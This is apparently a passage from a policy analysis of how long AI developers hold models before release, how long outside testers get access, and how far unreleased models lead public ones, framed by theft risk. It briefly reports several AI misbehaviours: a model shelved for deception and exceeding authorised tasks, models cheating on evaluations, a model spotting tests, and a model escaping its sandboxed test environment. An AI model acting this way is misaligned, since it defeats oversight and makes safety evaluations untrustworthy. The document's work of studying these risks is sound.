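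This gives a developer a reason to wait, but Sottiaux did not say that OpenAI had waited for it. He was also promoting a product that had gone on sale two days earlier, so his figure of six months may be too high. More importantly, if Astra helped OpenAI's staff that much, a rival company that had stolen it in August could have gained the same help without ever attempting a cyberattack with it.

### Smaller updates

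Anthropic released two weaker models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, to ordinary customers between 7 April and 9 June, while it was withholding Mythos Preview from them. It had less to decide before these releases because it had already concluded that Mythos Preview could not dramatically speed up AI research, one of the dangers it assesses. It could assume the same of two less capable models. Mythos 5 was more capable than all three, so Anthropic had to assess that danger again.

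This shortcut works only for dangers that grow with a model's abilities, because a weaker model can still behave worse than a stronger one. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Opus 4.8 did about as well as Mythos 5, and both did slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

Frequent releases are weak evidence of short waits, because a company that finishes a model every month and holds each one for six months will still release one every month. GPT-5.5 is better evidence, assuming it is the model codenamed Spud. The Decoder reported in March that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by 24 April. If pretraining ended in March, the wait was less than eight weeks, compared with more than six months for GPT-4. Spud was newly pretrained, so it may not have been a small update. Short waits may be normal for any model that does not alarm its developer.

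### Models with no release date

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a small update it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

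A bad test result stopped the release of GPT-6.1, so finding the same problem in half the time would not have brought its release any closer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, at least 34 days after the report about GPT-6.1. If OpenAI made the new version by training GPT-6.1 further, it spent those weeks repairing one model. If it made GPT-6.2 separately, GPT-6.1's window between training and release has no end date, like that of Mythos Preview. GPT-6.1 was probably the less attractive of the two to steal, since its deception would also have been a problem for a thief.

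On 8 September, five days after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 copies of the model worked as agents at the same time, according to Liberty. OpenAI probably had this model, or an early version of it, before it launched Astra.

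If OpenAI had launched Astra earlier, it would probably still have had an unreleased model to steal. When a developer always has a better model in preparation, shortening one model's wait reduces the danger only if that model is the one a thief would have wanted. A thief inside OpenAI's systems might have wanted Astra in August, but by September would probably have preferred its successor.

### The reasons for waiting

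| Model | Earliest sign of a working model | General release | Known wait | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Staff use, 24 February | None | 42 days to restricted release | Hacking skills |
| GPT-5.5 | End of pretraining, reported in March, if it was Spud | By 24 April | Probably under 8 weeks | Probably ordinary post-training |
| Fable 5 | Safeguard testing, weeks before launch | 9 June | Several weeks or more | Building safeguards |
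| GPT-5.6 | Safeguard testing, weeks before 26 June | 9 July | About 4 weeks or more | Testing safeguards; government request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal tests, early August | 3 September, businesses first | 27 days or more | Building safeguards and securing the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Report of its shelving, 28 September | None | No end date | Failed alignment tests |

All six models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they aren't evidence of how long Google, xAI or Meta waited to release theirs. They fit a rough pattern in which large jumps in hacking ability lead to long waits. Part of that pattern may again come from which delays the companies chose to publicise.

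None of the companies cited a shortage of computing capacity to explain these delays. OpenAI mentioned capacity only in connection with a faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras chips. It planned to offer that version to selected customers while it added capacity. Capacity may have mattered more than the companies admitted. Fable 5's high price suggests that it is expensive to run, and companies look better blaming safety than a lack of chips. Anthropic also left room for other reasons when it said that it withheld Mythos Preview "largely" because of its hacking skills.

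The effect of requiring longer tests would depend on what else a developer was waiting for. If a regulator had required four more weeks of testing for each model, starting when the company was ready for a restricted release, Anthropic could have tested Mythos-class models during the 63 days it spent preparing for Fable 5, perhaps without delaying the public release or lengthening its exposure window. OpenAI was ready to give GPT-5.6 to partners on 26 June, so four more weeks would have moved its general release from 9 July to 24 July at the earliest, adding at least 15 days to its exposure window.

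## How long outside testers had each model

Outside testers usually get a frontier model for between a few days and three weeks before its release, so their work takes up only a small part of most waits between training and release. METR, for example, had six days to test OpenAI's o1-preview, although the project behind that model was about ten months old. Giving testers more time need not delay the release by the same amount, because they can work on an earlier snapshot while the developer finishes the model.

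### Access times since 2024

Michael Chen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026). He compiled the list with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked it, and he asks readers who need verified information to consult the original documents. In the table below, the access times for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from the developer's or tester's own report. Those for earlier models come from passages Chen quotes.

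METR did much of this testing. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. Apollo Research tests models' alignment, and SecureBio tests them for biological knowledge that could be misused.

It is easier to find out who tested the models released since June 2026 than how long the testers had them. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI began the restricted release. It listed what OpenAI had supplied, but not when. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation of this kind typically takes at least one to two weeks. If METR followed its usual process, it had access by roughly 12 to 19 June, 20 to 27 days before general release.

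| Model | Release | Outside tester | Access before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Individual experts | About 2½ months, inferred | Chen |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Chen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Chen |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | Chen |
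| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July; 3 weeks of work | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days | Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
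| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | From 24 January; under 12 days | Anthropic; Chen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, restricted | METR | Limited window in March | METR |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | METR | Probably 20 days or more | Estimate from METR |
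| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | UK institute | Not established | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Gray Swan, a security firm | Not established | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Unnamed partner | Not established | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | Not established | METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* |

GPT-4o seems to have had by far the longest outside testing, but its testers were individual experts, whereas nearly all the other rows concern organisations that did a defined piece of work. OpenAI gave the experts a series of snapshots from early March 2024 until late June, more than a month after it launched the model, but did not say how long any of them worked. GPT-4's experts, whom OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022, each worked only 10 to 40 hours. Among the organisations with published access dates, METR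 had the longest access, to GPT-5. It received its first snapshot on 10 July 2025, shared preliminary results on 1 August and published its report when OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

Access may have become shorter since then. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. The published figures only partly support this. METR had six or seven days with two OpenAI models before GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after it, so its longer access to GPT-5 looks more like an exception than the start of a decline.

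In September 2026, Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had earlier paused some outside hacking tests after an incident that it blamed partly on failures in security controls. It is unclear whether that was why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

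### Why the figures are rough

Testers may spend only part of their access period testing. CAISI had Opus 4.5 for a week and spent "at least 2–3 days" trying to get dangerous biological ideas out of the model. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days. It ran automated tests, and three of its experts spent a total of about 22 hours in conversation with the model. Apollo received its first snapshot of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday and another on the following Monday. Testers also told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with capped usage, so they can't make up for a short access period by running more tests at once.

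Developers and testers may also count time differently. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 "spanned 15 days", while METR said it took three weeks. The two figures match if OpenAI counted only working days. In 2024, Google said only that outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks".

The snapshot that testers examine may differ from the model the public gets, so their results need to be checked against the final model. After the UK institute had tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared it with the final model. The final model refused harmless requests somewhat less often and said somewhat more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, which the institute had looked for. With Opus 4.6, the institute itself later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

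Chen's list includes only models for which someone published the length of access, and he warns that many others had outside tests of unknown length. A missing METR result also does not mean that METR had no access. METR says that it has limited capacity, may skip releases, and can take a long time to publish a measurement after starting it. It tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 but did not add the result to its public list until 8 May. The published access times, like the published waits, may therefore not be a fair sample.

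### What testers lose when time is short

A tester with six or seven days barely has time to run METR's standard evaluation, which measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, and has no time to follow up on anything surprising. METR first sets up access, learns how the model behaves and tries it on a small set of tasks to choose the best software for running it. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its systems break or a task needs fixing. Finally, people review the runs in which the model may have cheated.

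*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed, so they may miss a dangerous ability, or overestimate one because they had no time to check. The argument rests on published evaluations and discussions with experts. It would be stronger if someone had compared what similar teams found in one week and in four weeks with the same model.

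Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how short access limits outside testing. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often described the situation as a test, so its good behavior might not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo concluded that it would learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It decided to give no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one. In a summary that Anthropic published, Apollo wrote that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

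The UK institute had three working days with the same model, Opus 4.6, and found no case in which the model sabotaged AI safety research. But it ran into a similar problem. When the institute showed the model two conversations and asked which was a test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. The institute warned that the model might act differently when it had a real opportunity for sabotage, and that its tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

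METR's work on GPT-5 benefited from greater access and better methods as well as from time. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer, in *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, that the access and methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR might have learned less in six weeks without the reasoning or the answers than in three weeks with them.

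More time would not solve every problem testers face. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had even odds of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if its cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for anything above 16 hours. Running them for another month would not have settled which estimate was closer, because METR needs harder tasks. It could build those before it receives a model, but this costs money. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

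### The benchmark of 20 business days

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as the time that companies that signed the Code should give outside testers. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure but calls it "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", so a small update might need less.

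Of the models with published dates for an outside organisation's access, only GPT-5 could have met the benchmark of 20 business days. There were 20 business days between 10 July and the day before its release, but METR may not have had access for all of them and says its evaluation took three weeks. METR's work on o3 took about 15 business days, but that was before the Code existed. The UK institute had eight days with Opus 4.5, and SecureBio had eight with GPT-5.5. Each period included six weekdays, less than a third of the benchmark. The institute had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the benchmark.

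These shortfalls don't prove that Anthropic or OpenAI broke the Code, because the word "most" in it allows for exceptions. Several testers also worked on each model, but adding their days together would be misleading. Three teams with a week each still have only a week to find something odd, design a new experiment and run it.

### How many days compliance would add

Twenty business days take 28 calendar days, or longer if there are public holidays. If a developer was otherwise ready to release a model, giving outside testers their full time would add 28 days to the exposure window, or fewer if the developer already spent some of that time waiting for them. The UK institute would have needed 17 more business days with Opus 4.6, which is 23 to 25 calendar days depending on where the weekends fall.

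If testing ran alongside post-training, the delay would depend on when the developer had a snapshot worth testing. A snapshot ready at least 28 days before the planned release would cause no delay, while one ready 18 days before would delay release by ten days. The next table applies this to models with a published date for when outside testers, staff or the developer's own evaluators had a working version, using the earliest date known.

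| Model | Working snapshot by | Release | Days between | Most that parallel testing would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 | 0 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 | 21 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 | 17 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 | 16 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, restricted | 42 | 0 days |
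| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 | 7 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 28 | 0 days |

The true delays would probably be smaller, because most of these developers must have had a usable snapshot before they gave one to testers. Anthropic could have given testers 20 business days with Opus 4.6 without delaying its release if it had a suitable snapshot by 8 January. OpenAI would have needed a snapshot of GPT-5.5 by 26 March, which would have left little time if this was the model whose pretraining it finished in March. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, the models that caused the most concern, would not have been delayed, because their developers were already holding them back for other reasons.

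Parallel testing works less well for safeguards, which developers often finish last. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch. OpenAI's own testers found that the final version blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks they had verified. The UK institute could not properly test that version for itself, and more weeks with an earlier snapshot would not have helped. Charnock and colleagues raise the same difficulty about models in general, because a model that changes a lot during a 20-day test may end up too different from the version testers saw.

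A developer could deal with this by giving testers most of their time during post-training and a short period at the end to check the final model and its safeguards. If that last check took five business days and no other work was happening, it would add seven calendar days to the wait instead of 28. Testers would also be more likely to find a serious flaw while the developer was still training the model and could fix it more easily.

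Testers can also keep testing during a restricted release, as OpenAI's did with GPT-5.6. They gained about eight American business days, but only because OpenAI let its partners use the model before testing had ended.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, gives another reason for earlier testing. In a post quoted by Axios, he argued that a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal testing, so public release is no longer the important barrier. If he is right, 20 days of testing just before release would come too late for some of the worst dangers, and developers should start earlier even if it saved them no time. Their staff would then have to support testers for longer and supply new snapshots as the model changed.

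### What testers receive

Testers rarely need a copy of the weights. They usually send requests through an interface, as customers do, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI gave METR this kind of access to the final snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to customers. For SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off the filter that blocks dangerous biological content.

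Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, testers see only the model's answers and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the numbers behind an answer, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them see all the model's internal calculations. Deeper access makes tests more accurate, because testers can look for abilities the model does not display when asked, but it also reveals more to a thief. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct some of the weights.

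Developers can allow even white-box testing without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer much of this access through a controlled interface or let testers work on its premises. It can also limit each account to what the tester needs, record what the tester does and close the account automatically on an agreed date.

A longer test through an interface therefore gives thieves more time to reach the developer's servers, but it does not put the weights in more places. Testers' access mostly adds a risk of unauthorised use. An intruder who took over a tester's account could ask a version of the model without safeguards for help with a cyberattack until the developer noticed. In April 2026, a group that included a contractor's employee got into Mythos Preview, which showed that outsiders' access can be a weak point.

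Testers are also a small share of the outsiders who use a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners, and Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how the company gives a small group of customers its new models days before everyone else. Giving a handful of testing organisations three more weeks would add few accounts to those a developer already has to protect.

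Testing can itself cause security problems, because testers give models difficult hacking tasks. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sealed-off test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing, was more serious. Longer tests give a model more chances to break out, so developers and testers would need to secure the test environment as well as the weights.

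## How far unreleased models are ahead

A given delay before release gives a thief a bigger lead when models are improving faster. At Anthropic, the developer with the best public evidence, models were probably improving about twice as fast in 2026 as in 2024 and most of 2025. From late February to late September 2026, the models its staff could use were ahead of its public models by an average of about two months of progress at the 2026 pace. A model stolen early in its wait for release could probably have stayed ahead of every freely downloadable model for more than four months.

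### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Most of this evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it needed scores for unreleased models as well as public ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time researchers at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR also lists pretraining measurements and forecasts for a future model, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have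 unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

Readers have to take much of the result on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR lives on donations and took no payment for the work. METR acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies if it criticised the redactions. One member of its team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

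METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

### The capability index

The main measurement that METR could publish uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can still compare models that have become too capable for individual benchmarks to distinguish. Anthropic adds internal benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

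A point on the index is hard to interpret by itself, but it can be compared with how quickly scores rise. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing 29 by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

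The interval understates the uncertainty about the speed-up. When METR analysed the same scores in other ways, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and it got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers might tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Adding the internal models makes that harder to argue. dprkay thinks the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a pace about 1.6 times as fast as before.

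A one-time jump in capability benefits a thief as much as a faster pace of progress does. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, or roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6, its best public model when staff got Mythos. At the 2025 pace of 15 points a year, an 8-point gain would have taken more than six months. Staff got an early version only 42 days before the restricted release, but anyone who stole the model in that time would have gained that much progress.

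The difference from GPT-4's time is larger still. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If METR's 1.9-fold speed-up came on top of that, the pace in 2026 was about 1.9 × 1.9, or 3.6 times that of 2022 and 2023. GPT-4 waited about 210 days for release. At the 2026 pace, the same amount of progress would take about 58 days, or about 79 using METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. The comparison is rough because it combines an industry-wide index with one developer's scores, but it suggests that a two-month wait in 2026 exposed about as much progress to theft as GPT-4's seven months did.

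### Lags between staff use and release

METR's chart shows Anthropic's public models alongside snapshots the company was using internally. According to Brinton's November 2026 essay *If it's not safe for the public*, the chart places each snapshot at "the date most Anthropic employees could use them". Most staff get a model only after pretraining ends, so lags measured from this date are shorter than the full exposure window.

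The chart gives a lag in days only if the reader also knows which public model a snapshot became, but METR gave most of the snapshots code names. The first snapshot is the early version of Mythos Preview, in late February. That matches Anthropic's published date of 24 February. Fable 5 launched 105 days after that date.

METR identified another snapshot four days after publishing the chart. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote that it had evaluated the snapshot labelled "Model 3 Early". It made its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later. METR had published its summary of Mythos 5 on the day that model came out. If it did the same here, Mythos 5.2 waited more than 47 days, because METR needed time with the model before it could report anything.

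That is longer than the known waits for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which were about four weeks each, though those are also minimums. Mythos 5.2 was an update to an existing line of models, so its wait is some evidence against the idea that developers hold a model for long only when a big jump in its abilities alarms them.

The minimum for Mythos 5.1 is much shorter. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days before publishing its results on 1 September, so a working version existed at least two weeks before that date. Anthropic's staff probably had it before METR did.

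The last snapshot in Brinton's calculation is "Model 4", which most employees could use by late September. Judging by its number, it appears to be newer than Mythos 5.2. If it is, and if Anthropic still had not released it when Brinton's essay appeared on 24 November, it had already waited about two months for release.

dprkay noticed that Model 2 and Model 3 Early each have the same date on the chart as a public model, and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. The post takes this to mean that each pair came from the same pretrained model. Anthropic may also have been giving staff its next version at about the time it launched the previous one. In that case a thief who broke in on launch day would have found something better than the model that had just gone on sale, though only by about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year.

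Even a small difference on the index can matter in practice. METR judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR based this mainly on the model's performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

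### The average lead

Brinton used the chart to compare the best internal snapshot with the best public model on each day from late February to late September. The internal snapshot led by about 5 points on average. The essay cites this lead to argue that companies should do their research only with models they have released.

The average rises to 5.4 points after allowing for "the period where Fable was rolled back", almost certainly the 19 days in June when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 to comply with the US government's order. The size of the increase supports this reading. Brinton's period lasts about 212 days, so adding 0.4 points to the average requires an extra lead of about 4.5 points on each of the 19 days. That is about how far Mythos Preview is above Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own figures, and customers had to fall back on a similar model, Opus 4.8, during the shutdown. Another adjustment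 brings the average down to 4.5.

Converting points into months takes one step: divide the lead by the number of points gained per year, then multiply by 12.

| Average lead | At the 2026 pace, 29 points a year | At the earlier pace, 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 1.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 points | 2.1 months | 4.0 months |
| 5.4 points, with Fable 5 shut off | 2.2 months | 4.3 months |

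The 2026 pace is better for estimating how soon public models would catch up with a stolen one, because public models were improving at that pace too. A 5-point lead amounted to between about six weeks and just under three months, depending on where the true speed-up fell within METR's confidence interval.

The lead varied widely around the average. It was probably close to 8 points in March, when staff had Mythos Preview and customers had Opus 4.6, and it was under 2 points on at least one later date. A thief who could choose when to break in would have gained far more in March than just after a major launch.

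Brinton's figure also compares Anthropic's models only with each other. If another company's public model was better than Anthropic's on a given day, a thief would have gained less than the chart suggests, because they could have bought access to that model. On the other hand, Fable 5's score in the index reflects everything Mythos 5's weights can do on the benchmarks, even though Fable 5 passes many hacking and biology requests to a weaker model. The lead in those areas therefore shrank much less than the index suggests when Fable 5 came out.

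Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, and METR says it is uncertain how far the scores reflect ability in less tidy work. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. But in an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritise. A thief who wanted help with well-defined jobs, such as finding flaws in software, would probably benefit more from a few extra benchmark points than a thief who needed good judgement.

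### Days or capability

In an exchange in September 2026, one side estimated that companies hold updates for two to six weeks before release and newly pretrained models for one to three months. The other side replied that capability is the right measure. These informed opinions are compatible, because the first is about how long a model is exposed to theft before release and the second is about how much capability a thief would get.

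The estimates in days roughly match the known dates. GPT-5.5 probably waited less than eight weeks after pretraining. Mythos 5.2 waited at least 47 days, slightly over the six-week limit for an update. The 105 days from staff use of Mythos Preview to Fable 5 also slightly exceed the three-month upper limit, though that count spans two different models.

At 29 points a year, a wait of two to six weeks corresponds to a lead of about 1 to 3 points, and a wait of one to three months to about 2 to 7. Brinton's average of 5 points falls inside the second range. It is higher than expected if Anthropic had held back only routine updates, probably because Mythos Preview dominated the first months of the period.

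Days are still the right unit for estimating the chance of a theft, since every extra day gives thieves another opportunity, but capability matters for the size of the loss. A regulator's 60-day cap on waits would limit the chance of a theft but not the size of the loss, because models progressed about 2.5 points in 60 days at the old pace and nearly 5 at the new one.

### What the lead is worth to a rival developer

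A rival developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

In this argument, progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. For the overall pace of progress to have doubled, Anthropic must therefore be improving its methods perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, multiplying the work by some number speeds up discovery only by the square root of that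 number, so the researchers' work must have sped up four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

If this is roughly right, a stolen internal model could be worth a lot to a developer with plenty of chips. But that developer would already have its own models and could buy access to public ones, so it would gain only the extra help the stolen model provides beyond those. Running thousands of copies would leave fewer chips for experiments, and the developer would still need good researchers. METR reports that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

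The estimate has other weaknesses. It depends on the overall speed-up being close to two. If the true figure is 1.3, researchers would need much less help from AI to reach it. METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up relies partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### How long a stolen model would stay ahead

A stolen model loses its value in two stages. First, the developer or a competitor releases an equally good model, and the thief no longer has a lead over paying customers. The thief can still run the stolen model without a developer's controls, but that advantage disappears later, when someone publishes the weights of an equally good model and anyone with enough hardware can do the same.

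Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the most capable models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 7-point gap is similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The newest models in the comparison seem to date from October 2025, so the lag may have changed since.

Three months may be too short even for 2025. At 15 points a year, a gap of 7 points would take more than five months to close. In one case in Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek took about that long to nearly match OpenAI's o1. Its May 2025 update to the open-weight model R1 scored 139.6, and a version of o1 released 162 days earlier scored 140.6. The average can still be three months if open models sometimes catch up quickly and then fall behind again when a strong new model comes out.

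The total time ahead is the remaining wait before release plus the open-weight lag. The next table gives the total for a lag of three months and for a lag of five and a half months.

| Date of theft | Ahead of paying customers | Ahead of free models, 3-month lag | Ahead of free models, 5½-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026, early Mythos Preview | 105 days | 196 days | 272 days |
| 23 September 2026, early Mythos 5.2 | 47 days | 138 days | 214 days |
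| Release day of any model | 0 days | 91 days | 167 days |

These figures apply if no competitor releases an equally good model first and the thief leaves the stolen model unchanged. A skilled thief could keep it useful for longer by training it further. The table also doesn't separate progress by field, though open models may catch up at different speeds in programming, hacking and biology.

On these numbers, most of the time a stolen Mythos 5.2 would have stayed ahead of free models comes after its release. Stealing it on 23 September instead of on release day would have lengthened that time by about half with a three-month lag, and by less than a third with the longer lag. For Mythos Preview, early theft would have more than doubled that time with the three-month lag. A criminal group that would otherwise use free models therefore has good reason to steal a model even after it goes on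 sale. A customer who can already pay for the best public model has less reason to steal one at launch, and gains most from stealing the next model before its release.

Delaying a release might also slow open models. Some of their developers rely on distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, and they can't easily start until that model is available. If open models depend heavily on distillation, a 28-day delay could keep an already stolen model ahead of them for up to 28 more days. If open models would catch up on the same date anyway, the delay only prolongs the thief's lead over paying customers.

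## Security incidents and assessments of weight protection

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have emerged in the year since. But outsiders have repeatedly obtained other things that developers meant to keep private, including staff messages and a draft announcement, and have used an unreleased model.

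### Incidents before 2026

Some model weights have leaked from people who were allowed to have them. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, a model made by the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Bengio and colleagues presumably don't count these cases as theft because nobody broke into the developers' servers. A model like Claude Mythos could not easily leak this way, because Anthropic lets partners send it requests without giving them the weights.

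A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models, according to Delaney and Acharya (2025) in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. The breach happened early in the year, possibly before GPT-4's launch in March. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but not the public, who learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024.

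In July 2025, a staff member at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Anyone who found the leak could presumably have queried the models, but nobody has reported a theft of their weights.

### Mythos in March and April 2026

Fortune revealed the existence of Mythos on 26 March, 30 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version and 12 days before Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a searchable data store. The draft contained no weights, and the files would have helped a thief mainly by showing what to steal. It is unclear how long they had been publicly accessible.

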